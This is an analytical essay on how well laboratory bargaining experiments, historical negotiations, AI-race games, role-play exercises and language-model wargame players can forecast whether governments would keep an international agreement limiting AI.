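| Weight on next year | Longest lag that passes the retaliation threshold | Longest lag that passes the trust threshold | Average delay before agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1 year | 2 months |
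| 0.8 | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | 5 months |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 4.8 years | 11 months |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 10 years | 23 months |

Raising the yearly weight from 0.8 to 0.95 adds about a year and a half of bargaining, but lets the agreement survive much slower detection. This would be worthwhile for a trade deal but might not be for AI, since both sides could make a lot of progress during another 18 months without limits.

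Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. If states can split the difference and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know each other's costs, a state may hold out to show that it can manage without a deal, and theory doesn't settle whether a longer future then means more delay. Fearon's argument probably applies better to disputes where a middle position is hard to find, such as whether an agreement covers military systems, than to disputes where states can easily split the difference, such as the number of yearly inspections.

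States gain less from winning better terms when an agreement is short, so they should agree on a two-year pause in AI training faster than on a permanent limit. But a pause is harder to keep because states know when it will end.

In the model, governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain hard over it, and may as well sign terms they don't intend to observe. A long quarrel over the details of inspections can therefore be a better sign of future compliance than a quick signature. For the same reason, good compliance with past treaties may be weak evidence of how well states would keep a strict one. Fearon cites George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that states agree only to as much cooperation as they expect to be able to enforce.

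Tingley tested another way in which a long future can lead to conflict. A side that is getting stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so the declining side may prefer to fight now.

In each round of Tingley's game, the rising player offered the declining player a share of a resource worth 1. If the declining player refused, both lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. The declining player had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 30 percent chance from the second round on.

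With a continuation probability of 0.7, refusing at once is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.7) − 0.2, or 2.13. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the rising player hands over the whole resource in the first round, because later offers will be poor. Theory therefore predicts that the declining player will always refuse. With a continuation probability of 0.3, refusing is worth only 0.8, and accepting a generous first offer can be worth more.

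Tingley had 72 students play, half with each continuation probability. Once experienced, they refused 63 percent of first offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short, a marginally significant difference. Among offers of at least 0.7, which should have been acceptable when the future was short, the rates were 61 and 35 percent, a clearly significant difference. The differences were in the predicted direction, but in theory players should have refused every time with a long future and never with a short one.

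A state that leads in AI but expects its rival to overtake it resembles the declining player. It might refuse an agreement that left the rival free to catch up, and the more its leaders cared about the next decade, the more reason they would have to refuse. But an agreement that slowed both programs equally could preserve the balance of power. If the chances in Tingley's lottery stayed the same in every round, the declining player would have no reason to fight early. The leading state's decision therefore depends largely on whether the limits would stop the shift in power, and whether it could verify that they had.

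### From minutes to years

The laboratory finding most likely to hold in diplomacy is that slow detection of defection makes cooperation less likely. Only the direction of the effect has to carry over, and the survey found the same direction across many payoffs and subject pools. The finding assumes that the terms are settled and the balance of power is stable. If either assumption fails, a longer time horizon can reduce cooperation, so a forecaster should check both before assuming that patience makes cooperation more likely.

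The importance of trust should carry over to governments too. Students who could have sustained cooperation often didn't, because they were unsure of each other, and governments have better reason to doubt each other than strangers in a laboratory do. It is therefore valuable for a government to comply early and visibly, for example by opening a data center to inspectors before the treaty requires it.

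The size of the effect is much less certain. Two governments negotiating their first agreement on advanced AI won't have had 14 practice games. If they behave like people in their first game, a longer future may raise cooperation by closer to 13 points than 61. But governments have decades of experience with nuclear and trade agreements, and their diplomats can explain the logic of retaliation to each other, which anonymous players usually can't.

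The experiments also hardly tested impatience. They simulated a long future with a high chance of another round a few seconds later, so players never had to wait years to benefit from restraint.

The payoffs in these experiments also stay the same from round to round, whereas the temptation to cheat on an AI agreement could grow as the technology improves. If the temptation payoff T rises from 5 to 9, the retaliation threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the trust threshold from 0.6 to 0.78. With a yearly weight of 0.8, an agreement that detects cheating after a year would still pass both thresholds, but one that takes 16 months would fail both. If the two governments can foresee when their agreement will fall below the thresholds, that date acts like a known last round, and one of them may start preparing to defect years beforehand.

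## Laboratory predictions checked against real negotiations

So far, the claim that slow detection makes governments less cooperative rests on theory and on experiments with students. A better test would compare laboratory results with what negotiators have done. Few scholars have tried this, and even a close match may be weak evidence. Experimenters who already know how the talks ended may build a game that ends the same way. If every serious theory predicted the outcome, the match is no reason to prefer the laboratory finding to its rivals. And if researchers publish only the matches, nobody can tell how often laboratory predictions were wrong.

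Many comparisons pair an experiment with one historical illustration. *Rationalist Experiments on War*, for example, combines experiments on crisis bargaining with an analysis of Japan's calculations before the Pacific War. A case chosen by the researcher can show that a mechanism is possible outside the laboratory, but not how common it is.

### Trading emissions by fax

In September 1996, Peter Bohm, an economist at Stockholm University, tested a laboratory result with teams representing Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The teams traded reductions in carbon dioxide emissions by fax over four working days. Each country had to bring its emissions in 2000 down to their 1990 level, either by making all the cuts at home or by paying another country to cut more than that country's own target required.

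The commitments were imaginary, so a team's only reward for a good deal was reputation. Each team submitted an estimate of its costs beforehand, and three outside economists were to publish how well each country had done.

*Nordic Negotiations on CO2 Emissions Reduction* (Bye and Kverndokk 1996) describes the talks from the Norwegian side. Norway had to cut 5.4 million tonnes, which would have cost $456 million at home. The last tonne cut at home would have cost about $140, while Finland was selling reductions for $50 to $55. By the end Norway had bought 3.5 million tonnes, mostly from Finland, and lowered its costs by 37 percent. The four countries together achieved almost 90 percent of the possible savings from trade.

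Before the talks, Bohm and Carlén tested several designs in a laboratory to find suitable rules, and all were highly efficient (*Emission quota trade among the few*, 1999). A failure would probably have become public too, because a group set up by the Nordic Council of Ministers had launched the project and outsiders were judging it. Bye and Kverndokk wrote down their conclusions before they saw the other countries' trades, and they left in their incorrect guess that the market had split into two halves with different prices.

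However, ordinary market theory also predicts this success, as it did for Vernon Smith's auctions. The rules also assumed that every country had accepted a binding limit and would meet it, which is what a forecaster of defection wants to know. Not all the negotiators were diplomats. Norway's team was Bye and Kverndokk themselves, two researchers at the national statistics office.

One accident did involve a broken contract. On the first day, Sweden agreed to sell Norway a million tonnes at $50 a tonne. The next morning the organizers closed the market for three hours because they weren't sure that every country had reported the right costs. They let everyone cancel contracts without the usual 15 percent penalty. Sweden cancelled, which cost Norway about $80 million by its team's estimate. Finland, which had also sold Norway a million tonnes, kept its contract.

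Sweden probably left the contract out of ordinary self-interest. It later asked Norway for as much as $80 a tonne and bought two million tonnes from Finland at an average of $50, so selling at that price no longer seemed to make sense for it. The normal penalty of $7.5 million might have kept Sweden in the contract, since it could have bought the million tonnes it owed from Finland for about what Norway was paying. Even between friendly neighbors with nothing real at stake, the penalty for leaving may have decided whether an agreement survived new information. However, this is only one contract, and nobody repeated the session with the penalty in place.

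### Mediators in crises and in the laboratory

Mediation is one of the few subjects that the same researchers have studied with both experiments and historical records. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) used the International Crisis Behavior data set, which covers crises between states since the end of the First World War. Crises with a mediator more often involved compromise and ended in agreement, and tension afterwards tended to stay lower. In the experiments, people negotiating a crisis also reached agreement more often when they had a mediator, finished sooner, and were happier with the result.

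Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2006), in a book with the same main title as the 2003 article, distinguish three styles of mediation. A facilitator helps the parties communicate, a formulator proposes possible agreements, and a manipulator offers rewards or threatens sanctions. The 2003 article also reports that manipulation was more likely than facilitation to produce a favorable outcome. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) examined crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that manipulation had the strongest effect on formal agreement, while facilitation did the most to produce a lasting reduction in tension.

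Historical data alone can't establish that mediators cause agreement, because mediators choose which crises to enter. Suppose that 60 percent of easy crises and 20 percent of hard ones end in agreement whether or not anyone mediates. If mediators enter 80 of 100 easy crises and 20 of 100 hard ones, 52 percent of mediated crises will end in agreement, compared with 28 percent of the others. Mediation would appear to nearly double the rate of agreement even though it had no effect. If mediators prefer hard crises, their choices can hide a real benefit. Beardsley (2006) devotes a chapter of *Politics by Means Other than War* to this problem.

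Experimenters decide at random which groups get a mediator, which doesn't happen in real crises, but their experiments lack real stakes. Because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, matching results are better evidence than either would be alone. They support a direction of effect, that mediation makes agreement more likely.

The match is a weaker test of laboratory prediction. The 2003 article presents both kinds of evidence together, so the experiments didn't forecast a pattern not yet seen. Any theory of self-interested bargaining also predicts that sanctions and rewards will work, since they change the payoffs. The same team produced both kinds of evidence, and if they had conflicted, it might have kept adjusting the simulation or might have published the contradiction as a more interesting result.

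Manipulation, the mediation style that worked best, is also the hardest to use for an AI agreement. The mediator must be able to offer rewards or threaten penalties, and no third party has much leverage over both the United States and China.

### The test ban as a simulation

Researchers have twice compared experiments with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all nuclear tests except underground ones. The political scientists P. Terrence Hopmann and Charles Walcott made one of these comparisons in the 1970s. They had people negotiate a simulated version of the treaty, giving some groups news that international tension was rising and others news that relations were improving.

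In the laboratory, rising tension made negotiators more hostile and less willing to yield, and they agreed on less. Hopmann and Walcott then coded statements from the records of the real talks and reported a similar pattern, with exchanges between negotiators getting worse when relations outside the talks did.

This comparison has an advantage over most because it covers the process of negotiation as well as its result. Whether a treaty is signed is a single observation, but a record of the talks contains thousands of statements. If the simulation's mechanism were wrong, some of those statements should have contradicted it.

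But the treaty was about a decade old when the simulation appeared, and the designers had modeled the simulation on it, so some resemblance was built in. The same applies to *Simulating international disarmament negotiations*, which describes a simulation with a historical setting. Its experimenters induced strong disagreement about which of two disarmament issues mattered more. Resemblance to past talks is a reason to take such a simulation seriously, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

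The timing of the treaty also favors a rival theory, that extreme tension can help negotiations by frightening leaders into compromise. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, the three powers had been negotiating over tests since 1958 and kept getting stuck, mostly on how to verify compliance. They succeeded only after the Cuban missile crisis. Both theories could be right, with tension harming talks while it lasts and relief helping them afterwards. But this treaty can't test that combined theory, which is based on the treaty's own history.

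### Announced concessions

The second comparison concerns a plan that the psychologist Charles Osgood published before the treaty, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state that follows it takes these steps:

1. It announces publicly that it means to reduce tension.
2. It announces a small, specific concession that the rival can check, and carries it out on schedule.
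3. It invites the rival to respond in kind, but doesn't make the concession depend on a response.
4. If no response comes, it continues with further small concessions for a while.
5. It keeps enough force to defend itself, and answers any attempt to exploit it.

The plan addresses a weakness of tit-for-tat, which is that two players who have both just defected will keep defecting because each copies the other. One of them has to cooperate first, but an unexplained concession can look like a mistake or a trick. A player who announces the concession in advance lets the rival know what it means, and following through gives later announcements some credibility.

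With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a state in a mutual race loses 1 by restraining itself for a round. If the rival then switches to lasting restraint, the state gains 2 in every later round, which is worth 8 when the weight on the next round is 0.8. A single attempt is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of succeeding. (This assumes that the lost round doesn't give the rival a permanent lead. If it might, as some people expect with AI, the attempt needs much better odds.)

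The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested versions of the plan in prisoner's dilemma experiments, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. In a 1978 experiment by Lindskold and Collins, people cooperated more with a programmed opponent when it announced cooperative moves and then made them than when it played tit-for-tat. This held for small groups as well as individuals, which makes the aggregation problem a little less worrying here.

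*The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, interprets a 1963 exchange of gestures between the United States and the Soviet Union as a trial of the kind of strategy that Osgood had proposed. On June 10, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. The Soviet press printed the speech, and Khrushchev welcomed it and soon announced a halt in the production of strategic bombers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5.

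Osgood's proposal came before Kennedy's speech, but Lindskold's experiments came after both the speech and Etzioni's article, so they can't count as a forecast of what happened in 1963. At most, they show that a mechanism already seen in history can also work among students.

There are other possible explanations for 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Both had carried out large series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have a few years earlier. Tit-for-tat also explains the events as well as GRIT does, because Kennedy began by cooperating and promised to continue only while others did. The two strategies differ in what a state does when its rival fails to respond, but the Soviet government responded within days, so the case doesn't distinguish between them.

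The case was not chosen at random either. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defense research organization CNA, deliberately includes initiatives that failed. In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal within two weeks. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union declared that it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did the same. A moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

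Kennedy's 1963 pledge was conditional, as were the Soviet halt in 1958 and Eisenhower's offer that year, which was an exchange rather than a concession. A defender of GRIT could say that the 1958 initiatives didn't follow Osgood's steps and so don't count as failures of GRIT, but by that standard Kennedy's pledge doesn't count as a success either.

### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Scott Barrett, one of the outside economists who judged the Nordic trades, later worked with Astrid Dannenberg on games about climate negotiations. In these games, a group that does too little suffers a catastrophe. Their main result is that players cooperate well when they know the exact threshold for catastrophe and badly when they don't.

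The payoffs in one version of the game show why. Five players each have 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive chips worth €1. Each chip contributed pays every player €0.05. If the group contributes too few, each player loses €20.

Suppose everyone knows that the group needs 75 chips, and each player plans to give 15. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but causes a catastrophe that costs him €20, so he has no reason to cheat. If the others give nothing, he can't reach 75 alone and has no reason to contribute. The game is now a five-player stag hunt, a coordination problem that a treaty can solve just by setting each player's contribution.

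If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 chips, each extra chip above 50 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player. With the ordinary return of €0.05, contributing an expensive chip earns its owner €0.45 but costs him €1, so he keeps it. Contributing it would have earned the five players €2.25 in total, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma in which each wants the others to pay.

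Between these two cases there is a dividing line. If the threshold lies within a range of *w* chips, one more chip lowers the risk by 1/*w*, and giving it pays when

20/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

This is true as long as the range is no wider than about 21 chips. Up to that width, an agreement to contribute enough to be completely safe is self-enforcing, but if the range is wider, each player gains by contributing less.

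Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the catastrophe might cost €10 or €30 with equal probability, a risk-neutral player treats it as a loss of €20, and one missing chip still triggers it. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) derived both results from theory, and Barrett's experiments with Dannenberg then supported them. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg) tested the dividing line and found that behavior was highly sensitive to uncertainty close to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these and later experiments and reports that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

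Barrett and Dannenberg concluded from their first experiment that climate negotiations were practically certain to fail, because scientists will never know the threshold exactly. Governments have done less than their own goal requires, but the pledges they made after the 2009 Copenhagen conference were already clearly inadequate by 2012. A plain prisoner's dilemma with no threshold also predicts this failure. The contrast between known and unknown thresholds distinguishes the theory, but in climate diplomacy the threshold is always unknown. To check the contrast, we would need comparable negotiations over a danger whose threshold everyone knew.

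The experiments are a reason for caution about what a treaty limit on AI can do. Governments could agree to ban training runs above a certain size without knowing the size at which a system becomes dangerous. Exceeding the limit by 5 percent would then add only a little to the risk, and the violator would share that risk with everyone else. The limit would make violations easier to define, but it would not create the incentive to comply that a known catastrophic threshold does.

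### Pledges, grades and the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target and other countries review its progress. Barrett (2015) noted in a talk that October that such a review is "cheap talk" in theory and shouldn't affect behavior, but that people in earlier experiments had been sensitive to social feedback. He announced an experiment to find out which was right.

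Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 German students play the game with the uncertain threshold in 39 groups of five. Each group first chose a collective target. Players then made nonbinding pledges of individual contributions, and contributed in two stages. In three versions, they also graded one another on the scale used in German schools, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's earnings.

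In every version, groups pledged less than their target on average and contributed less than they had pledged. When players knew that a graded review would come right after the pledges or at the end, they proposed targets about 13 chips higher out of 100, and pledges rose too. Contributions hardly changed when the review came early or halfway through. When it came at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher than without review, though this difference was not quite statistically significant, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent.

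With about ten groups in each version, and contributions ranging from 25 to 95 chips when the review came last, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. It doesn't show that review is useless. (In a laboratory test of a different pledge-and-review procedure, based on a model by the economist Bård Harstad, efficiency rose in every setting.)

Barrett and Dannenberg also compared the groups by how well they did:

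| Chips contributed by the group | 75 or more | Between 50 and 75 | 50 or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of groups | 11 | 22 | 6 |
| Average target | 93.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| Average total of pledges | 91.4 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
| Average first-stage contribution per player | 12.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The six worst groups pledged about four-fifths as much as the best ones, but their members contributed less than half as much in the first stage. First-stage contributions therefore separated the groups much better than pledges did. Part of this difference is automatic, since first-stage contributions count towards the total. But the grades players gave each other in the halfway review also depended on contributions and not on pledges. At the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade for the same contribution.

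Of the experiments discussed here, this one has the best claim to be a forecast. The journal received Barrett and Dannenberg's paper on December 20, 2015, eight days after governments adopted the Paris Agreement and years before anyone could see whether they would keep their pledges. The paper was also published even though its main effect was small and mostly insignificant, so at least one disappointing result was not kept out of the literature. However, one part of the pattern was not a forecast, because analysts had already calculated in 2015 that the pledges would miss the goal.

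In later evidence, as in the experiment, targets exceed pledges and pledges exceed action. The goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, but the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carry out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. NewClimate Institute's *Greenhouse gas mitigation scenarios for major emitting countries* (2021) found only ten countries on track to meet their existing targets. It also noted that a country already behind falls further behind when it adopts a more ambitious target. That resembles the experiment, in which review raised targets more reliably than contributions.

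Le Quéré and colleagues (2021) compared emissions in 2016–2019, the first years after the Paris Agreement, with emissions in the previous five years. Emissions fell in 64 countries, but their combined cut was only about a tenth of what the Paris goals would require worldwide. The combined increase in 150 other countries was more than twice as large as that cut.

Countries seem to have met their 2020 Copenhagen targets more often than laboratory games would suggest. *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* (Eskander et al., 2024) examined 34 countries and found that 12 missed their targets. The other 22 met them within their own borders, though for seven of them, emissions abroad linked to their imports rose.

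Some of this success was luck, because the pandemic cut emissions in 2020, the target year. Reason's *U.S. More Than Meets Pledged Copenhagen Climate Accord Greenhouse Gas Emissions Cuts* reports an estimate that American emissions fell by 10.3 percent that year, to 21 percent below their 2005 level. The United States had pledged a cut of about 17 percent. If emissions had stayed at their 2019 level, they would have been only about 12 percent below 2005, and the country would have missed its target. Countries could also choose pledges they expected to meet anyway, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about treaties would suggest.

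The Paris pledges don't clearly support a strategic explanation either. *Credibility dilemmas under the Paris agreement* suggests that their content may partly reflect rushed drafting and consultations with international organizations, rather than each state's calculated interest. A government that overpromises because its officials were rushed leaves the same gap between pledge and action as one that never meant to comply.

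More fundamentally, the laboratory result comes from comparing groups with and without review, but Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that nobody will ever observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement. National records can therefore confirm that action lags behind promises, but not that review does little to close the gap. Players also could not leave the game, whereas the United States has withdrawn from the agreement twice.

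An AI agreement might offer a better test if governments introduced inspections for some of its limits earlier than for others and published compliance with each. Until then, the experiment gives modest reason to expect that states will promise more without doing much more if they only grade one another's restraint. An early sacrifice, such as closing a data center before the deadline, should count for more in a forecast than a higher pledge.

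## AI race experiments, wargames and language models as players

Nobody can check a forecast about limits on AI against experience until governments have a record of keeping or breaking them. But researchers can make their games more like the real situation. Some have turned the AI race into a game for paid volunteers. Others ask people who know the subject to act as governments, or have language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play the officials.

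### Two companies in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

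Winning was risky for anyone who had played Unsafe. A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all his earnings from the race. Its probability was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of his moves that had been Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players also earned points in every round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
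| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player scores more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, as with defection in a prisoner's dilemma. But each player gets 2 points if both choose Unsafe and only 1 if both choose Safe. Game theorists call a game with this payoff order, T > P > R > S, Deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma, R is larger than P. If the race consisted only of these payoffs, neither player would want an agreement to play Safe.

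The prize and the risk of a setback change this. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each gets 9 points plus half the prize, or 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each has 18 + 50 = 68 points, but may lose them all. The same arithmetic gives these average totals for players who never change their move:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
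| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the whole race is still Deadlock. At 60 and 90 percent it is a stag hunt, because mutual safety is worth more than racing against a Safe rival. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 percent, and no group played at a risk in that range.

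Players could also change their move during the race, which again gives them a reason to play Unsafe. A player who plays Unsafe once against a Safe rival wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has a 10 percent chance of a setback and averages about 99 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

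### What the players did

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Among the 338 people they analyzed, the average share of Unsafe moves after the first round was 56 percent in both groups. They also expected people who took more risk in a separate gambling task to play Unsafe more often, but found no such link.

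The first of these null results is fairly informative because, with groups of this size, the data are compatible with a change of up to about six percentage points in either direction, but not with a large one. So raising the danger from serious to extreme did little to restrain anyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after a revised model had predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other groups. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this.) But 69 percent of this group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the groups at 60 and 90 percent risk, and they played months later. The difference is no longer statistically significant in the regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

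The main positive finding, which comes from exploratory analysis, is that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a simple regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. The effect is smaller and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own usual level of Unsafe play. The effect is probably real, because its direction fits the tit-for-tat play that economists see in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. An experimenter could test it by having a computer choose the rival's moves at random.

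The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, the subject of the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression includes the player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

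Position in this race is also hard to separate from past behavior. Since each Unsafe move is worth an extra half step, a player is behind only if he has played Unsafe less often than his rival. Cautious people therefore tend to fall behind and stay cautious, which could hide a real fear of losing. To measure that fear, experimenters would have to give some players a head start at random.

### From companies to states

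Players in this race could not make promises, so the results don't show whether states would break an agreement. At most, they bear on whether a state without one will match a rival's recklessness. They suggest that it will, and that visible caution by one side may encourage caution in the other. But after every round, players saw their rival's move and accumulated risk. A government that can't see what a rival laboratory is doing has to guess, and if it guesses "Unsafe", the same tendency to match would start a race that neither side intended.

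A setback also affected only the winner, who lost his own points, so losing the race could be better when the maximum risk was 90 percent. A player who starts with Safe and then copies a rival who always plays Unsafe finishes half a step behind. Over nine rounds he keeps 16.6 points for certain, whereas he would average 6.8 if he matched the rival from the start. A government in second place could not count on being safe if the winner's AI might cause a disaster across borders.

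Shared risk could make players more cautious or less. They might hold back to avoid harming the other person, which wasn't a possible motive in this experiment. But holding back would also protect them less, because a reckless rival could still endanger them. The finding that players ignored the difference between 60 and 90 percent therefore doesn't show that governments would ignore a warning about a danger to everyone.

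The volunteers played as companies, for a bonus of at most £5. A version of the game for forecasting treaties would need a disaster that affects all players, the option to sign an agreement setting a limit, and moves that players could hide, none of which would be difficult to program.

### Acting out the AI race

Role-playing exercises already include treaties and secrecy. In Intelligence Rising, teams of usually two or three people act as the US and Chinese governments and as technology companies trying to build an extremely powerful AI. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses any two policy actions and a direction for its research, and can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice.

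*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it complied or tried to cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research resources defected.

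A forecaster might take this as a high rate of defection, but "at least one" makes it look higher than it is. If four parties sign, and at least one of them defects in 70 percent of games, each may be defecting only 26 percent of the time. With two parties at the same rate, at least one would defect 45 percent of the time. (The 70 percent is only an illustration, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues report neither the number of agreements nor the number of defections.)

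The players also knew that the exercise would end soon, and they made many of the agreements hastily in the final turns. Players in repeated games with a known end also defect as it approaches. And a facilitator who asks "Do you comply or defect?" reminds every team that it could cheat.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its most advanced AI a chance to wait, and no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, so their own opinions should have made them more cautious. But the rules discouraged delay by rewarding teams that achieved their aims before the game ended, whereas a minister who delays can still hope to deploy next year.

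Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had written records of 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mostly on memory. Their list of participants' affiliations includes AI companies, think tanks, universities and similar groups, but has no category for governments. Most participants were young, educated people in Europe and North America. They portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety, but that shows how Western players imagine Chinese leaders, and Chinese officials might play the part differently.

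These exercises are better at showing how an agreement might fail than how often. In quite a few games the losing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI, an option missing from a table with only "restrain" and "race". Others stole the leader's research, or secretly continued development after signing a treaty. A change of president often upset existing agreements. A forecaster can add each of these to the list of possible defections but needs other evidence to estimate its probability. This is close to what the designers intended, since *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which introduced an early version, presents the game as a way to explore plausible futures, identify critical decisions and educate people.

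### Wargames with officials and experts

Some older wargames are better documented and had more suitable players. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The officials chose not to launch nuclear attacks, partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better.

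*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Pauly, explains the choice of players. Other researchers had questioned whether the American public rejects the use of nuclear weapons, but the public doesn't decide whether to use them.

The officials' reasons are more useful to a forecaster than the bare fact that they held back. If a government keeps an AI agreement because it fears retaliation, it may cheat once it can do so undetected. If it thinks cheating would bring little advantage, it may comply even without inspections, at least until the technology changes. A laboratory game that records only "cooperate" can't separate these cases, but officials arguing around a table often say which one applies. (They may also give a respectable reason instead of the real one.)

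The officials' restraint matches history, as no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but wargames don't always produce this result. *Politically unthinkable*, a 2024 article, argues that nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice because scenario designers tend to leave out the political obstacles that leaders face in real crises.

Designers of AI exercises can also leave out such obstacles. An exercise that opens with a rival about to deploy a decisive system skips the years in which governments might have prevented that situation.

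Historical wargames also rarely repeat the same scenario, so nobody can tell whether a different outcome came from the players or the scenario. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) addressed this by running one game many times and varying what the players knew about cyber weapons that could disable nuclear forces. Some theorists expect such weapons to make a state strike first, before it loses the ability to strike. In games with 580 players in total, fear of these vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first. According to the Hoover Institution, Schneider developed the game as an alternative to surveys and interviews for studying rare and catastrophic events.

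The experiment had 580 players, but its sample was small because they made decisions in 115 groups, or about 29 groups in each of the four conditions. If 20 percent of groups in one condition did something, about 55 percent in another would have to do it for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Schneider and colleagues had to recruit about five people for each observation, while a laboratory can get 115 observations from 115 students in an afternoon. But using groups let them watch people argue about a crisis together, which bears directly on the aggregation problem.

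Computers can recover some of the lost control. Bethany Goldblum and her colleagues built an online wargame called SIGNAL to measure how certain nuclear weapons affect the willingness to use them. They also presented scenarios from the game to people in a survey experiment. When two methods address the same question, differences in their results can show how much the setting matters.

### Language models in place of officials

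A language model can play a wargame thousands of times at little cost. Researchers who want to use one in place of officials first have to find out whether it makes similar choices.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they planned for China's response after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The researchers gave the models the same material and had each one simulate whole teams, including their discussions.

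GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, matched the experts on only 10 and 9 actions, so better models were not automatically better substitutes. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and with 48 human teams, quite large differences could go undetected.

Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of the weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China wanted to escalate. Human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all responded only to the last of these. Two of these three agreements are therefore about changes that affected neither the humans nor the models, which is weak evidence that the two groups respond alike, as it was in the experiments on elites and the public.

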